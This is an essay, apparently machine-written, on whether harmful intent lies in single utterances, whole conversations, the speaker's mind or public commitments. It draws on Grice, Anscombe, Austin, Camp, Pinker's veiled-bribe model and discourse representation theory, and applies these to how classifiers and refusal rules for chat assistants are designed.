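# Whether Harmful Intent Lies in Single Utterances or in Whole Conversations

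## What "intent" and "utterance" mean, and the possible answers

Harmful intent in language is an aim to do harm that lies behind something a person says or writes. Courts look for it when they try people for making threats. Companies that run AI chat assistants look for it when they train classifiers (models that sort messages into allowed and harmful) and write rules about which requests to refuse. Philosophers and linguists have studied closely related questions since the 1950s, mostly with innocent examples. Their theories suggest looking for intent in different places, including the single remark, the conversation around it, the speaker's mind, and whatever the speaker can be held to afterwards.

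Chocolate is poisonous to dogs. A woman whose dog has just eaten half a bar asks a chat assistant, "How much chocolate is dangerous for it?" A man who wants to poison his neighbour's dog types the same question. Both have just mentioned a dog, so the meaning of "it" is clear. A correct answer would help both of them, although she wants to save a dog and he wants to kill one.

### Sentence, utterance and discourse

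The two people use the same sentence, a string of words whose conventional meaning does not depend on who says it or where. Each person produces a separate utterance, which is one use of a sentence by a particular speaker at a particular point in a context. They are also taking part in separate discourses. A discourse is a connected sequence of utterances by all parties, so it includes the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages.

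Harmful intent probably does not lie in the sentence alone, which may not even settle who or what the speaker is referring to. In *Speech Acts*, a survey of theories about what people do with words, Harris, Fogal and Moss give the example "He should be here by now". A speaker can use this sentence, with the same conventional meaning each time, to make an observation, order someone to fetch the missing man, blame him for being late, or make a threat.

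### Two intentions behind one question

Both askers mean the same thing by their question, in the sense of "mean" that the philosopher Paul Grice tried to define in *Meaning* (1957). Grice asked what separates telling people something from merely getting them to think it. Suppose a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X will become suspicious whether or not he recognizes what the man intends, just as he would if he had found the photograph by accident. If the man instead draws the scene, the drawing will have this effect only if Mr X takes him to be informing him of something rather than doodling. Grice concluded that a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends it to produce some effect in a hearer and intends the hearer's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. This is the communicative intention.

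When someone asks a question, the effect they intend is an answer. The dog owner and the neighbour both want the assistant to state an amount, and both expect it to do so because their words show that they want one. What the neighbour plans to do with the amount is not part of what he means. Grice argued similarly that if a speaker gives a man information to make him do something, the action the speaker hopes for is not part of the remark's meaning, because it depends on the man having the information and not on his recognising any intention to inform him. Grice said that only the "primary intention" bears on meaning.

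The usual starting point for intentions other than the intention to be understood is Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). It distinguishes expressions of intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts, which Anscombe also called a further intention. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump. In doing so he pumps water, replenishes the supply of a house, and poisons the people who live there, because the water is contaminated and he knows it. Each description after the first answers the question "Why are you doing that?" about the one before it, and so gives his intention in doing what the earlier one describes.

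The dog question yields two such series, which differ only in the last step. The owner and the neighbour both type the question in order to find out a dose, but the owner wants the dose in order to decide whether to ring the vet, and the neighbour wants it in order to prepare a bait. They share a communicative intention but differ in a further intention, and people mean this further intention when they speak of harmful intent.

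Anscombe attached a condition to further intentions that makes the difference more concrete than it may sound. A person who does one thing to make another happen cannot keep that intention while accepting that the other will not happen. If the neighbour learns that the dog is large and that the chocolate in his cupboard would not hurt it, he must change or abandon his plan. The owner would be relieved by the same news. This difference need not show in the question, but it may well show in what either of them types next.

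Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* draws another distinction that cuts across these, between what a speaker does in saying something and what the speaker brings about by saying it. A man who says "Shoot her!" to a companion urges or orders the companion to shoot, and may or may not persuade the companion to do it. Austin called acts such as urging, warning, asking and promising illocutionary acts, and acts such as persuading, alarming or stopping someone perlocutionary acts. As a rough test, a speaker can perform an illocutionary act by naming it, as in "I warn you that the bull is loose", but nobody says "I alarm you that the bull is loose".

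Both askers perform the illocutionary act of asking. Austin's perlocutionary acts differ from Anscombe's further intentions, because Austin allowed for effects that the speaker never intended, and a further intention can concern something the speaker will do later, alone and without speaking, such as leaving chocolate by a fence.

### Common ground, implicature and presupposition

Speakers leave much of what they communicate unstated. Common ground is what the people in a conversation jointly take for granted for the purposes of that conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of a woman who writes to two friends that she will be in town tomorrow. Both friends know this if she writes to them separately, but it becomes common ground between them when she addresses them in one message.

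An implicature is something a speaker means without saying it, which the hearer works out from the words and the context. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." She means that she is not going, though her sentence does not mean that. If Alan had asked about her plans for the day, the same answer would not have implied that she was missing the party.

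A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. "Have you cheated again?" presupposes that the person has cheated before, so someone who never cheated cannot properly answer yes or no. Hearers often go along with a presupposition they didn't already share to keep the conversation going, which linguists call accommodation.

Not everything that a hearer can rightly infer from an utterance is an implicature. Allott, in *Conversational Implicature*, describes an employee who puts on a croaky voice so that the boss will infer an illness and send the employee home. The employee wants the boss to draw this inference without noticing that it was intended, and so has not communicated an illness in Grice's sense. The neighbour's case is similar, except that he would rather nobody inferred anything. A shrewd hearer may correctly guess his plan, but the plan is still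 not an implicature of his question, because he did not mean the hearer to see it.

### Four answers

Few of the theorists named so far asked where an intent like the neighbour's lies, since they wanted to explain communication, not wrongdoing. The answers that follow extend their views, sometimes a long way.

Someone who starts from Austin will look for harmful intent in the utterance, since ordering a killing is already harmful, whether or not the killing follows, and so are threatening and inciting. This answer would be supported if, in many cases, a competent hearer could name the harmful act from one utterance and its immediate setting, and the rest of the conversation did not change the verdict. Pairs of utterances with the same words and the same illocutionary act, only one of which serves a harmful end, would count against it. The dog question seems to be such a pair. A defender may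 reply that the neighbour has only prepared to do something harmful, as he would by buying the chocolate. That reply is reasonable, but it means identifying harmful acts instead of intent. A single utterance may also leave unclear which act the speaker is performing. Harris and colleagues point out that "Can you lend me a hand tomorrow?" may be a request for help or only a question about whether help will be available, and that the conventions of English do not settle which.

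Theorists of discourse study units larger than the single utterance. Grosz and Sidner (1986), in *Attention, intentions, and the structure of discourse*, divided discourse into the sequence of utterances, a structure of purposes, and a record of where attention is focused. Jasinskaja (2018) explains that, on this approach, a discourse should pursue a recognisable goal and each part should make sense as a step towards it. Jasinskaja also distinguishes a speaker's goal of telling a hearer about a broken phone from the ultimate goal of getting help with it, which is close to the distinction between communicative and further intention. If the neighbour has spent ten minutes complaining about barking and asking when the dog is let out, his question about chocolate makes sense as a step in a plan.

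The discourse answer gains support if readers judge the same utterance more accurately once they see the turns before it. A change in judgement alone would not be enough, because extra context could just make readers more suspicious of everyone. The main difficulty is that these theories describe purposes that speakers reveal. Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, treats a conversation as a game organised around the questions that the parties are trying to settle, and Roberts, in *Solving for interpretation*, describes context as a structure on their "publicly evident intentions". A neighbour who pretends from his first message that the dog is his own has a purpose that is not publicly evident. A second difficulty is that a conversation may have no single purpose, as when a poisoner talks to an assistant built to be helpful. *Intentions and Information in Discourse* contains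 the objection that Grosz and Sidner's model does not distinguish between the beliefs and intentions of different participants.

For those who follow Grice, intent belongs to the speaker and the words are evidence of it. Harris and colleagues mention a case that suits this view well, in which a trader shouts "sell!" into two telephones and so orders two brokers to sell different shares. He makes one sound, and it seems to be his intentions that make it two orders. Grice thought that people work out what a speaker intends much as they work out why a man is running away from a bull, by looking at the circumstances and at any obvious purpose he has. Someone who calls for a pump at a fire, for example, does not want a bicycle pump. It is natural to treat words as evidence of further intentions in the same way, though this is not part of Grice's definition of meaning.

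Critics object that if intention determines meaning, a speaker could mean anything by any words. The usual reply is that a rational speaker cannot intend to convey what he believes the words cannot convey. This reply applies only to communicative intention, not to further intentions, since a man can ask an ordinary question for any purpose. Anscombe's position is harder to place. Holton, in *Anscombe II*, a lecture handout on her book, quotes her as allowing that an intention can be complete while it remains "a purely interior thing". Yet just afterwards she insists that what a man does is the first thing to consider in an enquiry into intention.

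The strongest evidence that intent lies in the speaker would be two identically worded conversations with different purposes that we could tell apart only by outside facts, such as a purchase or a confession. This answer would look weaker if outside facts rarely added anything to a full transcript, or if attempts to infer a speaker's purpose from their words did little better than guessing. The second result would make the answer hard to use without making it false.

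Commitment theorists look at what a speaker is publicly committed to rather than at the speaker's mental state. For the philosopher Robert Brandom, to assert something is to entitle others to draw inferences from it and to take on a duty to justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a commitment as a relation between the person who has it, the person to whom it is owed, and its content. If Fred promises Wilma to mow the lawn and she accepts, she can hold him to it even if he never intended to do it. Applied to harmful language, this approach holds that observers can identify a speaker's public commitments and should stop trying to identify intent.

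This answer works well when people agree on what a speaker can be held to but disagree about, or don't know, what the speaker privately wanted. It handles questions badly, because the neighbour who asks about chocolate commits himself to almost nothing, and certainly not to poisoning a dog. It also has trouble with hearers who refuse to acknowledge a commitment, since on the encyclopedia's account a commitment exists only if the other party accepts that it does. That condition fits promises better than threats. This answer also may not be independent of the speaker answer. Harris and colleagues note that someone who explains speech by intentions can treat the commitments as a by-product, because it would be uncooperative to try to make others believe something and then refuse to stand by it.

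### Why a designer has to choose

Whoever builds a classifier must decide how much text it reads and what its label describes. A classifier that reads one message at a time receives the same seven words from both askers, so it must allow both or block both. One that reads whole conversations can do better if the neighbour has revealed something incriminating, but people must first label whole conversations to train it, and it may have to wait several turns for any evidence. If the label is supposed to describe the speaker, earlier conversations and account records also become relevant, and a mistake amounts to a false accusation against a person, which is worse than a blocked message. A classifier of public commitments would look for what users have openly declared and would, by design, miss the silent poisoner. A team that never discusses these choices still makes many of them when it decides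 what the classifier reads and writes the instructions for its labellers.

People who write refusal rules face the same choice. They can forbid the assistant to tell anyone the dangerous dose, or forbid it only when the conversation points to a hostile purpose, when the user probably has one, or when the user has declared one. The owner gets no help for her sick dog under the strictest rule, while the most lenient lets the neighbour learn the dose as long as he doesn't say why he wants it.

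## An implied bribe

A policeman stops a driver for running a red light. The driver asks, "Is there some way we could take care of the ticket here?" Most people take this as an offer of money, though the sentence doesn't mention any. This is a stock example in work on indirect speech, and Pinker, Nowak and Lee build a small mathematical model around it in *The logic of indirect speech*.

The driver wants the officer to understand the offer, whereas the neighbour who asked about chocolate did not intend to communicate his plan. The offer is therefore part of the driver's communicative intention, and offering a bribe is wrong whether or not the officer takes it. If harmful intent ever lies in a single utterance, it should lie in this one.

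### From the question to the offer

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice explained how hearers get from a remark to an unstated meaning. He proposed that speakers follow a cooperative principle, fitting what they say to the current purpose and direction of the conversation. *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts* (Pinker, 2007) summarises the principle's four maxims. Speakers should say as much as the occasion requires and no more (quantity), be truthful (quality), be relevant (relevance), and be clear and orderly (manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative. For example, if a reviewer writes only that a singer produced a series of notes, readers conclude that the singing was bad.

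The officer can reason about the driver's question in the same way:

1. The driver has asked whether there is a way of dealing with the ticket at the roadside.
2. The officer assumes, until something suggests otherwise, that the question has a point.
3. Both of them know that drivers here pay or contest their tickets later, and each knows that the other knows it. If the driver were asking about official procedure, he would be asking for something he already knew, and the question would be irrelevant.
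4. The wording is also vaguer than a question about procedure needs to be. Someone who wanted to pay the fine at once could ask whether the officer takes cards.
5. An unofficial arrangement would give the question a point. The officer can decide not to write the ticket, some drivers pay officers for this, and anyone proposing it has a good reason to be vague.
6. The driver can expect the officer to work this out and has done nothing to prevent it. He therefore means that he would pay to avoid the ticket.

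Only the first step comes from the meaning of the sentence. The third depends on common ground about how people pay fines, and the fifth depends on what both men know about policemen and on which of them can issue the ticket. If the driver asked a clerk at a court's payment counter the same question, he would be asking to pay his fine.

The driver can also cancel the implicature. He can add, "I don't mean paying you anything, I just wondered if you could take the fine by card," without contradicting himself, although the officer may not believe him. He would contradict himself if he said, "If you let me go without a ticket, I'll pay you $50, but I'm not offering you money."

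A speaker can be able to cancel an implicature without having deniability. Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, describe a speaker who says that some men are chauvinists and then adds that all of them are. This speaker cancels the suggestion that some men are not chauvinists, but has nothing to hide and wants every hearer to understand the same thing. The driver, by contrast, has a selfish reason to withdraw his offer if the officer is honest and let it stand if the officer is corrupt.

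### When a veiled bribe pays

Pinker and colleagues model the driver's choice as a game in which he does not know which kind of officer he is facing. He has three options, with these results:

| | Dishonest officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Ticket | Ticket |
| Offer a bribe openly | Goes free, minus the bribe | Arrest for bribery |
| Imply a bribe | Goes free, minus the bribe | Ticket |

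Suppose the bribe costs $50, the ticket $200 and an arrest $2,000. The driver's expected cost for each row is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how common each kind of officer is.

| Share of officers who are honest | Say nothing | Open bribe | Veiled bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 | $147.50 | $57.50 |
| 50% | $200 | $1,025 | $125 |
| 90% | $200 | $1,805 | $185 |

An open bribe beats silence only if the share of honest officers is below (ticket − bribe) ÷ (arrest − bribe). Here that is 150 ÷ 1,950, or just under 8%. The veiled bribe beats both alternatives in every row. It would tie with the open bribe if every officer were corrupt, and with silence if every officer were honest.

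This result depends heavily on the bottom right cell of the first table, where the honest officer understands the offer and still only writes a ticket. If honest and corrupt officers were equally likely to act on a hint, the cost of hinting would fall between the cost of silence and the cost of an open bribe, so hinting could never be the best choice. With half the officers honest, and a hint that either kind acts on half the time, the driver's expected cost is $612.50, three times the cost of keeping quiet. A veiled bribe can be the best choice only if corrupt officers are more likely than honest ones to act on it. In Lee and Pinker's illustration, a corrupt officer takes the money once he is 80% sure it is on offer, while an honest one makes an arrest only at 99%, so the driver should choose words that leave the officer between 80% and 99% sure.

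The gap has to be wide, though not complete. If corrupt officers accept 80% of hints and half of all officers are honest, a veiled bribe stops being worthwhile once honest officers arrest more than about one in fifteen drivers who hint.

Lee and Pinker tested whether people see the situation this way. They asked Harvard undergraduates to imagine being stopped by police in a fictitious former Soviet republic, and varied the costs and the share of honest officers. The 23 students whose answers they analysed chose vaguer wordings as honest officers became more common. They also thought that an honest officer was less likely to make an arrest over an indirect offer than a corrupt one was to accept it. The sample is small, and the experiment measured only students' beliefs about how officers behave. The payoffs also do not explain why many students still preferred to be somewhat vague when every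 officer was corrupt and an open offer carried no risk of arrest. Lee and Pinker suggest that treating a person in authority as a trading partner is embarrassing in itself.

### When an implicature is safe

Grice's derivation assumes cooperation, but an honest officer wants to enforce the law and the driver wants to escape it. Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, argue that this conflict is a serious problem for Grice's theory. In their reconstruction, the hearer of an indirect answer must assume that the speaker has adopted the questioner's goal of learning the truth. If the hearer knows that the speaker has not, the derivation stops, and the hearer should treat the reply as no more than a random remark.

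In their main example, a prosecutor in court asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but it suggested that he had never had a personal account, which was false. The prosecutor had evidence that the answer was yes, and so had no reason to think Bronston was cooperating, but he still took the reply as a no.

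Asher and Lascarides conclude that people can draw implicatures without sharing aims. People expect an utterance to connect with what came before it, so they normally understand a reply as an answer if they can. Asher and Lascarides call a move "rhetorically cooperative" if a fully cooperative speaker might make it, whatever the actual speaker wants. Conflicting aims affect whether the implicature is safe, meaning whether the hearer can treat it as a matter of public record.

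Their test for safety uses another game. Let *p* be the probability that Bronston is the sort of witness who misleads. In their model, recording his "no" is worth 2 to the prosecutor if Bronston is not misleading him and −2 if he is, and recording no answer is worth 0. The expected value of recording the "no" is 2(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 2 − 4*p*, so the prosecutor should record it if *p* is below one half. Asher and Lascarides think he can reasonably start with a low *p*, since witnesses generally want to look helpful in front of a jury.

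This game leaves out a plain "no", which Bronston could have said. The test requires the hearer to add an utterance that would have stated the message outright, consider that the speaker avoided it, and check whether the same interpretation is still best. Suppose that *p* starts at 0.3, that a misleading witness would never say a plain "no", and that 70% of other witnesses would. Once the prosecutor considers that Bronston did not say it, *p* rises to about 0.59 and the expected value of recording a "no" falls to about −0.35, so the implicature is not safe. The prosecutor should have asked a direct follow-up question, as the US Supreme Court also held when it overturned Bronston's perjury conviction.

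Some implicatures are safe even between opponents. If Bronston had said that *only* his company had an account, he could not plausibly have denied giving a negative answer, because "only" contrasts the company with other possible account holders, and he was the obvious one. That negative answer would have been safe even though it was false, because for Asher and Lascarides safety concerns what a speaker is committed to, not whether to believe it. When the parties want the same thing, implicatures are generally safe. If a customer asks for seats in the dress circle and the box-office clerk offers two in the stalls, the clerk has told the customer that the dress circle is not available, and neither of them gains by pretending otherwise.

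The driver's offer fails the test, because he could have named a sum and probably would have if he were happy to have the offer on record. The comparison with Bronston is imperfect, though, because Bronston wanted the prosecutor to believe something false, while the driver wants the officer to understand something true but be unable to prove it. The driver can make his intention clear to the officer without publicly committing to it, so someone who looks for harmful intent in commitments would miss it.

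### Meaning something and being ready to deny it

Philosophers call what the driver does insinuation. In *Just saying, just kidding*, Camp describes an insinuating speaker as someone who says something innocuous to communicate something risky, and who can fall back on the innocuous meaning if challenged. The denial often works even when everyone present knows it is false. Camp's oldest example is Henry II, who is supposed to have asked whether no one would rid him of a meddlesome priest. After his knights killed Thomas Becket, he denied having meant to incite murder.

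Camp explains this by the assumptions a hearer needs to recover the risky message. These assumptions are unspoken, subtle and particular to the occasion, which makes them easy to use and hard to prove. A speaker who denies the message pretends that the conversation took place under slightly different assumptions, which would have made the words harmless. If the officer accuses the driver, the driver can pretend he didn't know how people pay fines.

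The officer's possible replies all have drawbacks. If he asks, "Are you offering me a bribe?", the driver can answer that only the officer has mentioned bribes. If he ignores the hint, the driver loses nothing. A corrupt officer may prefer to hint back, and the two can complete the deal without either mentioning it.

Still, Camp thinks insinuation gives only partial protection. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker had argued that nobody can ever hold a speaker to an insinuated message, because what the speaker meant depends on private intentions. Camp replies that a denial is acceptable only if some other reasonable interpretation would make the utterance at least minimally cooperative. When every reasonable interpretation includes the objectionable message, others can hold the speaker to it. If the driver holds out his licence with a $50 note folded inside and asks whether they can take care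 of the ticket, he will find it hard to offer another interpretation.

Insinuation fits awkwardly with Grice's sense of communication, since a speaker who wants an intention recognised has every reason to make it plain, but the driver does not want to make his plain and will disown it if he has to. One reply to Camp is that insinuation is only partly overt. Grice discussed an employee who plays bridge against her boss and wants him to win. Whenever she has a good hand, she gives a fake smile of pleasure. She wants him to see that the smile is fake and that it is meant to tell him about her cards, but she does not want him to see that she wants him to see this. On this view, the driver lets the officer see that he intends to make an offer, but at least partly hides his further wish that the officer recognise that intention.

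This description suits some bribes better than others. A nervous driver may well hope that the officer will get the idea without thinking about how he got it. When two experienced people exchange hints, each probably knows exactly what the other is doing at every level, and they hide it only from outsiders. In either case the officer can recognise the offer, which is the harmful part.

In *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability*, Monaco questions whether insinuating speakers must intend to use deniability. Some insinuate because it is more polite. A driver who hints at a bribe out of embarrassment, and who would admit it if asked, has still offered one, so a readiness to lie about it later cannot be what makes the utterance harmful.

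### Does deniability depend on what the hearer knows?

A speaker might get away with a denial because the hearer does not really know what the speaker meant. Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou defend an account of this kind in *On Deniability* (2023). Berstler describes their view in *Non-Epistemic Deniability* and argues that it covers only some cases.

In Dinges and Zakkou's first formulation, a speaker has deniability for an act if, after a denial, the hearer does not know whether the speaker did it. This explains why even a feeble denial can work. Berstler adapts an example from Camp in which a white estate agent suggests to a Black couple that they might be more comfortable in another neighbourhood, then denies that race has anything to do with it. The couple may find the denial outrageous yet not quite know that it is false. If people should act only on what they know, the couple are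 not entitled to lodge a complaint. In the final formulation, which leaves out knowledge, a speaker has deniability with respect to a particular response if the hearer's evidence is not good enough to justify that response.

This fits the traffic stop well. After hearing the question, an honest officer has enough evidence to become suspicious or to ask what the driver means, but not enough to arrest him. The driver's deniability therefore protects him from arrest but not from a follow-up question.

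Berstler argues that a speaker can also have deniability when the hearer knows what the speaker meant, because a social norm sometimes forbids people to acknowledge what they all know. In many workplaces, colleagues may insult each other as long as they do it by implication. The victim may not reply as if the insult had been open, even though both people understood it. Open secrets work similarly. Berstler imagines a town where everyone knows that waiters take bribes but nobody mentions it. A restaurant customer there asks a waiter whether there is a way to shorten the wait for a table. The waiter cannot say "We don't take bribes here" without revealing that he understood the question as the offer of a bribe, which he could only have done because he knew the secret.

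Dinges and Zakkou explain such cases differently. They say that the speaker is merely "untouchable", meaning that it would be unwise for the hearer to retaliate, as when the person who delivers the insult also controls the hearer's research funding. Berstler agrees that this is not deniability, because control over funding would protect the speaker however the insult was worded. By contrast, the social norms protect only people who hint. This seems right if the norms exist in the form Berstler describes, but Berstler presents them as hypotheses about how groups behave and supports them with invented examples. The argument therefore gives better support for the claim that such cases are possible than for any claim about how common they are.

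The disagreement affects what we can infer about an utterance from a successful denial. Where Dinges and Zakkou's explanation is correct, the denial succeeds because the words and setting left some doubt about the speaker's intention. Where Berstler's is correct, the hearer may have had no doubt but been prevented from saying so. A classifier does not have to be tactful, so the norms in Berstler's explanation need not stop it from labelling a veiled bribe as a bribe, but a lack of evidence still limits it.

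### The driver from abroad

Now suppose the driver comes from a country where motorists pay fines to the officer at the roadside and get a receipt. He asks, "Is there some way we could take care of the ticket here?" because he wants to know whether he can do that here too. He says the same words in the same situation, but he is not offering a bribe.

The derivation fails at its third step, because the foreign driver does not know the local procedure and is asking about it for an ordinary reason. If the officer takes the question as an offer of a bribe, he has reasoned sensibly from an assumption the driver does not share. Foreign number plates might be enough to make the officer reconsider.

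The utterance answer still holds here in a limited form. When both men know the procedure, the local driver's intention is complete as he speaks, and the officer can recognise it without waiting for another turn. Unlike in the chocolate example, the act is harmful without any further plan. But the officer can recognise the intention only by combining the utterance with what both men take for granted, and a transcript may contain very little of that. The example also doesn't show how to recognise the intention of a local man who puts on an accent. He intends the same harm as any other briber but has removed the evidence for it.

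More explicit wording can make up for missing context. One of the offers in Lee and Pinker's experiment included a suggestion to settle the matter without going to court or doing any paperwork. A visitor who expects a receipt has no reason to ask for that. Pinker and colleagues treat directness as partly a matter of how many of a remark's possible readings are bribes. By that measure, the extra words make the offer more direct, so a listener needs to know less about the driver to recognize a bribe.

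A driver can also spread the offer over several remarks. Pinker and colleagues describe one who begins with the beautiful morning, apologises for speeding, praises policemen who do their duty, asks about contributing to a police charity, and only then wonders about avoiding the paperwork. He can watch the officer's face after each remark and stop if the officer reacts badly. He may have intended a bribe from the start, but an officer who heard only the remark about the weather could not have known.

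### Reading in too much

Pinker argues that the honest officer doesn't arrest every driver who seems to hint at a bribe because some innocent drivers make the same remark. If he arrested everyone who made it, he would sometimes arrest the wrong person, and a false arrest harms him and his department.

How often the officer would be wrong to treat the question as an offer depends on how many honest drivers also ask it. Suppose he stops 1,000 drivers, of whom 100 hope to bribe him, and 80 of those ask whether they can take care of the ticket here. If 45 of the 900 honest drivers ask too, then 80 of the 125 people who ask, or 64%, are offering a bribe. On a road near a border, the sentence and its most natural interpretation would be the same, but 180 of the honest drivers might ask it because they are used to paying on the spot. The bribers would then be 80 of the 260 who ask, or about 31%,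 and the officer would be wrong more than two times in three.

Pinker and colleagues note that designers of language-understanding systems have to stop them from taking a request such as "Can you tell me ...?" literally. A system that learns to look behind the literal meaning can also make the opposite mistake and infer offers that nobody made. A classifier that receives only the driver's question, without his number plates or the local rules about fines, can at best estimate how often people who ask that question are offering a bribe.

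## One follow-up question in two conversations

Anyone who knows how drivers pay fines can understand the driver's question without having heard what came before it. Nobody can do that with the question about chocolate, because "it" refers back to an earlier sentence. Two users might lead up to the question like this:

- Conversation A: "My dog got into the pantry. How much chocolate is dangerous for it?"
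- Conversation B: "My neighbour's dog barks all night. I want it gone. How much chocolate is dangerous for it?"

Most readers will worry about the user in B, and few about the user in A. Both conversations end with the same seven words, so the worry must come from the sentences before them. Those sentences settle what "it" refers to and make some reasons for asking more likely than others. Linguists can describe quite precisely how a pronoun gets its reference, but less precisely how a hearer works out someone's reason for asking, and a harmful plan shows up only in that second step.

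### Why one sentence was too small a unit

Until about 1980, most formal theories of meaning dealt with one sentence at a time and gave its meaning by stating when it would be true. Pronouns that refer back to an earlier sentence did not fit this approach. One example is "A dog got into the pantry. It ate the chocolate." In standard logic, the first sentence becomes "There is something that is a dog and got into the pantry." The words "there is something" have no effect beyond the end of that sentence, so "it" has nothing to refer to in the next one. A logician can solve this by translating both sentences together, but then the translation of the first can't be finished until the speaker has stopped talking about the dog.

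The sentence "If a dog eats chocolate, it gets ill" raises a further problem. It is about every dog that eats chocolate, whereas "A dog got into the pantry" is about some particular dog. It is hard to see why putting "if" before "a dog" should change its meaning.

Hans Kamp (1981) and Irene Heim (1982) independently solved both problems in much the same way. They proposed that "a dog" adds a new item, called a discourse referent, to a record of the conversation, and later pronouns can pick out that item. The phrase itself means neither "some dog" nor "every dog". Which of these the speaker is talking about depends on where the referent stands in the record, particularly whether it is inside an "if".

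Heim used a pair of examples from the linguist Barbara Partee. A man drops ten marbles and says he has found all of them except one. He can then add that "it" is probably under the sofa. If he says instead that he has found nine of them, the same addition sounds wrong. Both reports are true in the same circumstances, but only the first mentions the missing marble. A theory that describes only when sentences are true cannot explain the difference. For Kamp and Heim, the meaning of a sentence therefore includes what it adds to the record of the whole discourse.

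### Building the two records

Kamp's version is discourse representation theory, and its record is a discourse representation structure, or DRS. In *Contextual Inference in Computational Semantics*, Monz defines a DRS as a set of referents paired with a set of conditions on them. The DRS is true if the world contains things that meet all the conditions at once.

Some conditions have smaller DRSs inside them, for instance after "not" or "if". A pronoun can refer only to an accessible referent, which is roughly one in the same DRS, in a DRS that surrounds it, or in the "if" part of a conditional when the pronoun is in the "then" part. A user who writes "I don't have a dog" cannot then ask how much chocolate is dangerous for "it", because the dog's referent is inside the negated DRS.

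Conversation A starts with "my dog", which presupposes that the user has a dog. Monz follows a theory by Rob van der Sandt that treats presuppositions much like pronouns. The hearer first looks in the record for a dog belonging to the user and, on finding none, can accommodate the presupposition by adding one. "The pantry" works in the same way. The record then grows as follows:

| Conversation A | New referents | New conditions |
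|---|---|---|
| My dog got into the pantry. | *s* (the user), *d*, *p* | *d* is a dog; *d* belongs to *s*; *p* is a pantry; *d* got into *p* |
| How much chocolate is dangerous for it? | *v* | *s* asks which amount of chocolate is dangerous for *v*; *v* = *d* |

The hearer has to work out the last condition, *v* = *d*. When the hearer reaches "it", *v* is unknown, and the accessible referents are the user, the dog and the pantry. English speakers don't normally call themselves "it", which rules out the user. Grammar allows the pantry, but chocolate cannot poison a pantry, so only the dog is left. Monz describes a program called DORIS that resolves such expressions by generating the possible readings and using a theorem prover to discard any that contradict the context. Such a program would need some information about pantries, as well as the rules of English, to discard the pantry.

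Conversation B has one more sentence and one more pronoun:

| Conversation B | New referents | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| My neighbour's dog barks all night. | *s* (the user), *n*, *d* | *n* is a neighbour of *s*; *d* is a dog; *d* belongs to *n*; *d* barks all night |
| I want it gone. | *u* | *s* wants *u* to be gone; *u* = *d* |
| How much chocolate is dangerous for it? | *v* | *s* asks which amount of chocolate is dangerous for *v*; *v* = *d* |

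The basic theory covers only statements, so the conditions for wanting and asking come from later extensions. Some of those extensions also give events their own referents, so "it" in "I want it gone" could refer to the barking, and the user might only want quiet. Most readers will take "it" to be the dog, but even then the record contains "gone", not "dead". People also want dogs gone when they hope the owner will move away or find the animal another home.

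Without the earlier sentences, the final question is incomplete, because it is about which amount is dangerous for *v*, and *v* has no value. No amount would be a correct answer, since one that would harm a terrier might do nothing to a horse. The hearer also can't fill the gap by accommodation, which means adding the missing referent to the record. On van der Sandt's theory, as Monz explains it, a hearer can do this only if the speaker's words describe the referent. "My dog" describes something the hearer can add, but a bare "it" must refer to something already in the record.

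A classifier that reads only the last message therefore cannot tell whether the user is asking about a dog, a rat in the cellar or a child. One remedy is to rewrite the message before classifying it, so that the question in B becomes "How much chocolate is dangerous for my neighbour's dog?" This version identifies the possible victim but leaves out the sentence in B that makes readers suspicious, so it could also come from a kind person looking after the dog for a weekend.

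### What the records leave out

The finished DRS for B contains the conditions that the user wants the dog gone and that he asks about chocolate, but nothing that connects them. Both conditions would also be true of a man who wants the dog gone but asks about chocolate because he has just seen his children throw some over the fence.

Segmented discourse representation theory, a later development of Kamp's theory, adds such connections. It gives each segment of a discourse its own record and states the discourse relations between segments. In "The dog was sick. It had eaten a whole bar", the second sentence explains the first, although no word in it means "because". Hearers know that eating a whole bar can make a dog sick, so they infer this relation by default, unless they learn something that rules it out.

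In A, the sentence about the pantry explains why the user is asking. For B, the theory has a relation called question elaboration, which holds when answering a question would help with a plan to achieve an aim behind an earlier utterance. If one person suggests meeting at the weekend and the other asks, "How about Saturday?", any answer helps them arrange the meeting. Applied to B, the relation would mean that an answer giving an amount of chocolate helps the user get rid of the dog, a link that the DRS lacks.

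Asher and Lascarides (2001), in *Indirect Speech Acts*, use a formal theory of discourse interpretation to define speech acts, and argue that some utterances behave as if they were two kinds of act at once. They compare these utterances with words that can belong to two incompatible types in a single sentence, such as "book" in "The book is heavy but well argued." "Can you pass the salt?" is both a question about an ability and a request. By analogy, the chocolate question in B may be both a question about an amount and a request for help in getting rid of a dog.

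Asher and Lascarides point out that a conventional indirect request can block its paraphrases from serving as requests. "Can you pass the salt?" is an ordinary request, but "Are you physically capable of passing the salt?" sounds like a medical enquiry, even though a hearer could infer a request from it by Gricean reasoning. A classifier could learn the conventional forms from their wording. But English has no conventional form for requesting help with a poisoning, so if the chocolate question is such a request, only its relation to "I want it gone" makes it one.

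*Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on later work by Asher and Lascarides, argues that even speakers with conflicting aims have to cooperate linguistically. To get a useful number, the user in B must use "it" to refer to something the assistant can identify. He can therefore hide why he is asking much more easily than what he is asking about.

Grosz and Sidner, who separated a discourse's purposes from its sequence of utterances, described a similar connection, in which one purpose dominates another if achieving the second contributes to achieving the first. If the user in B is planning a poisoning, getting rid of the dog dominates finding out the amount. But Grosz and Sidner counted an intention as a discourse purpose only if the speaker intends the hearer to recognise it, which excludes private intentions such as a wish to impress the hearer. The user openly states an aim when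 he says "I want it gone", but he may not intend the assistant to see that his next question serves it. In that case the poisoning is not one of the purposes in their structure.

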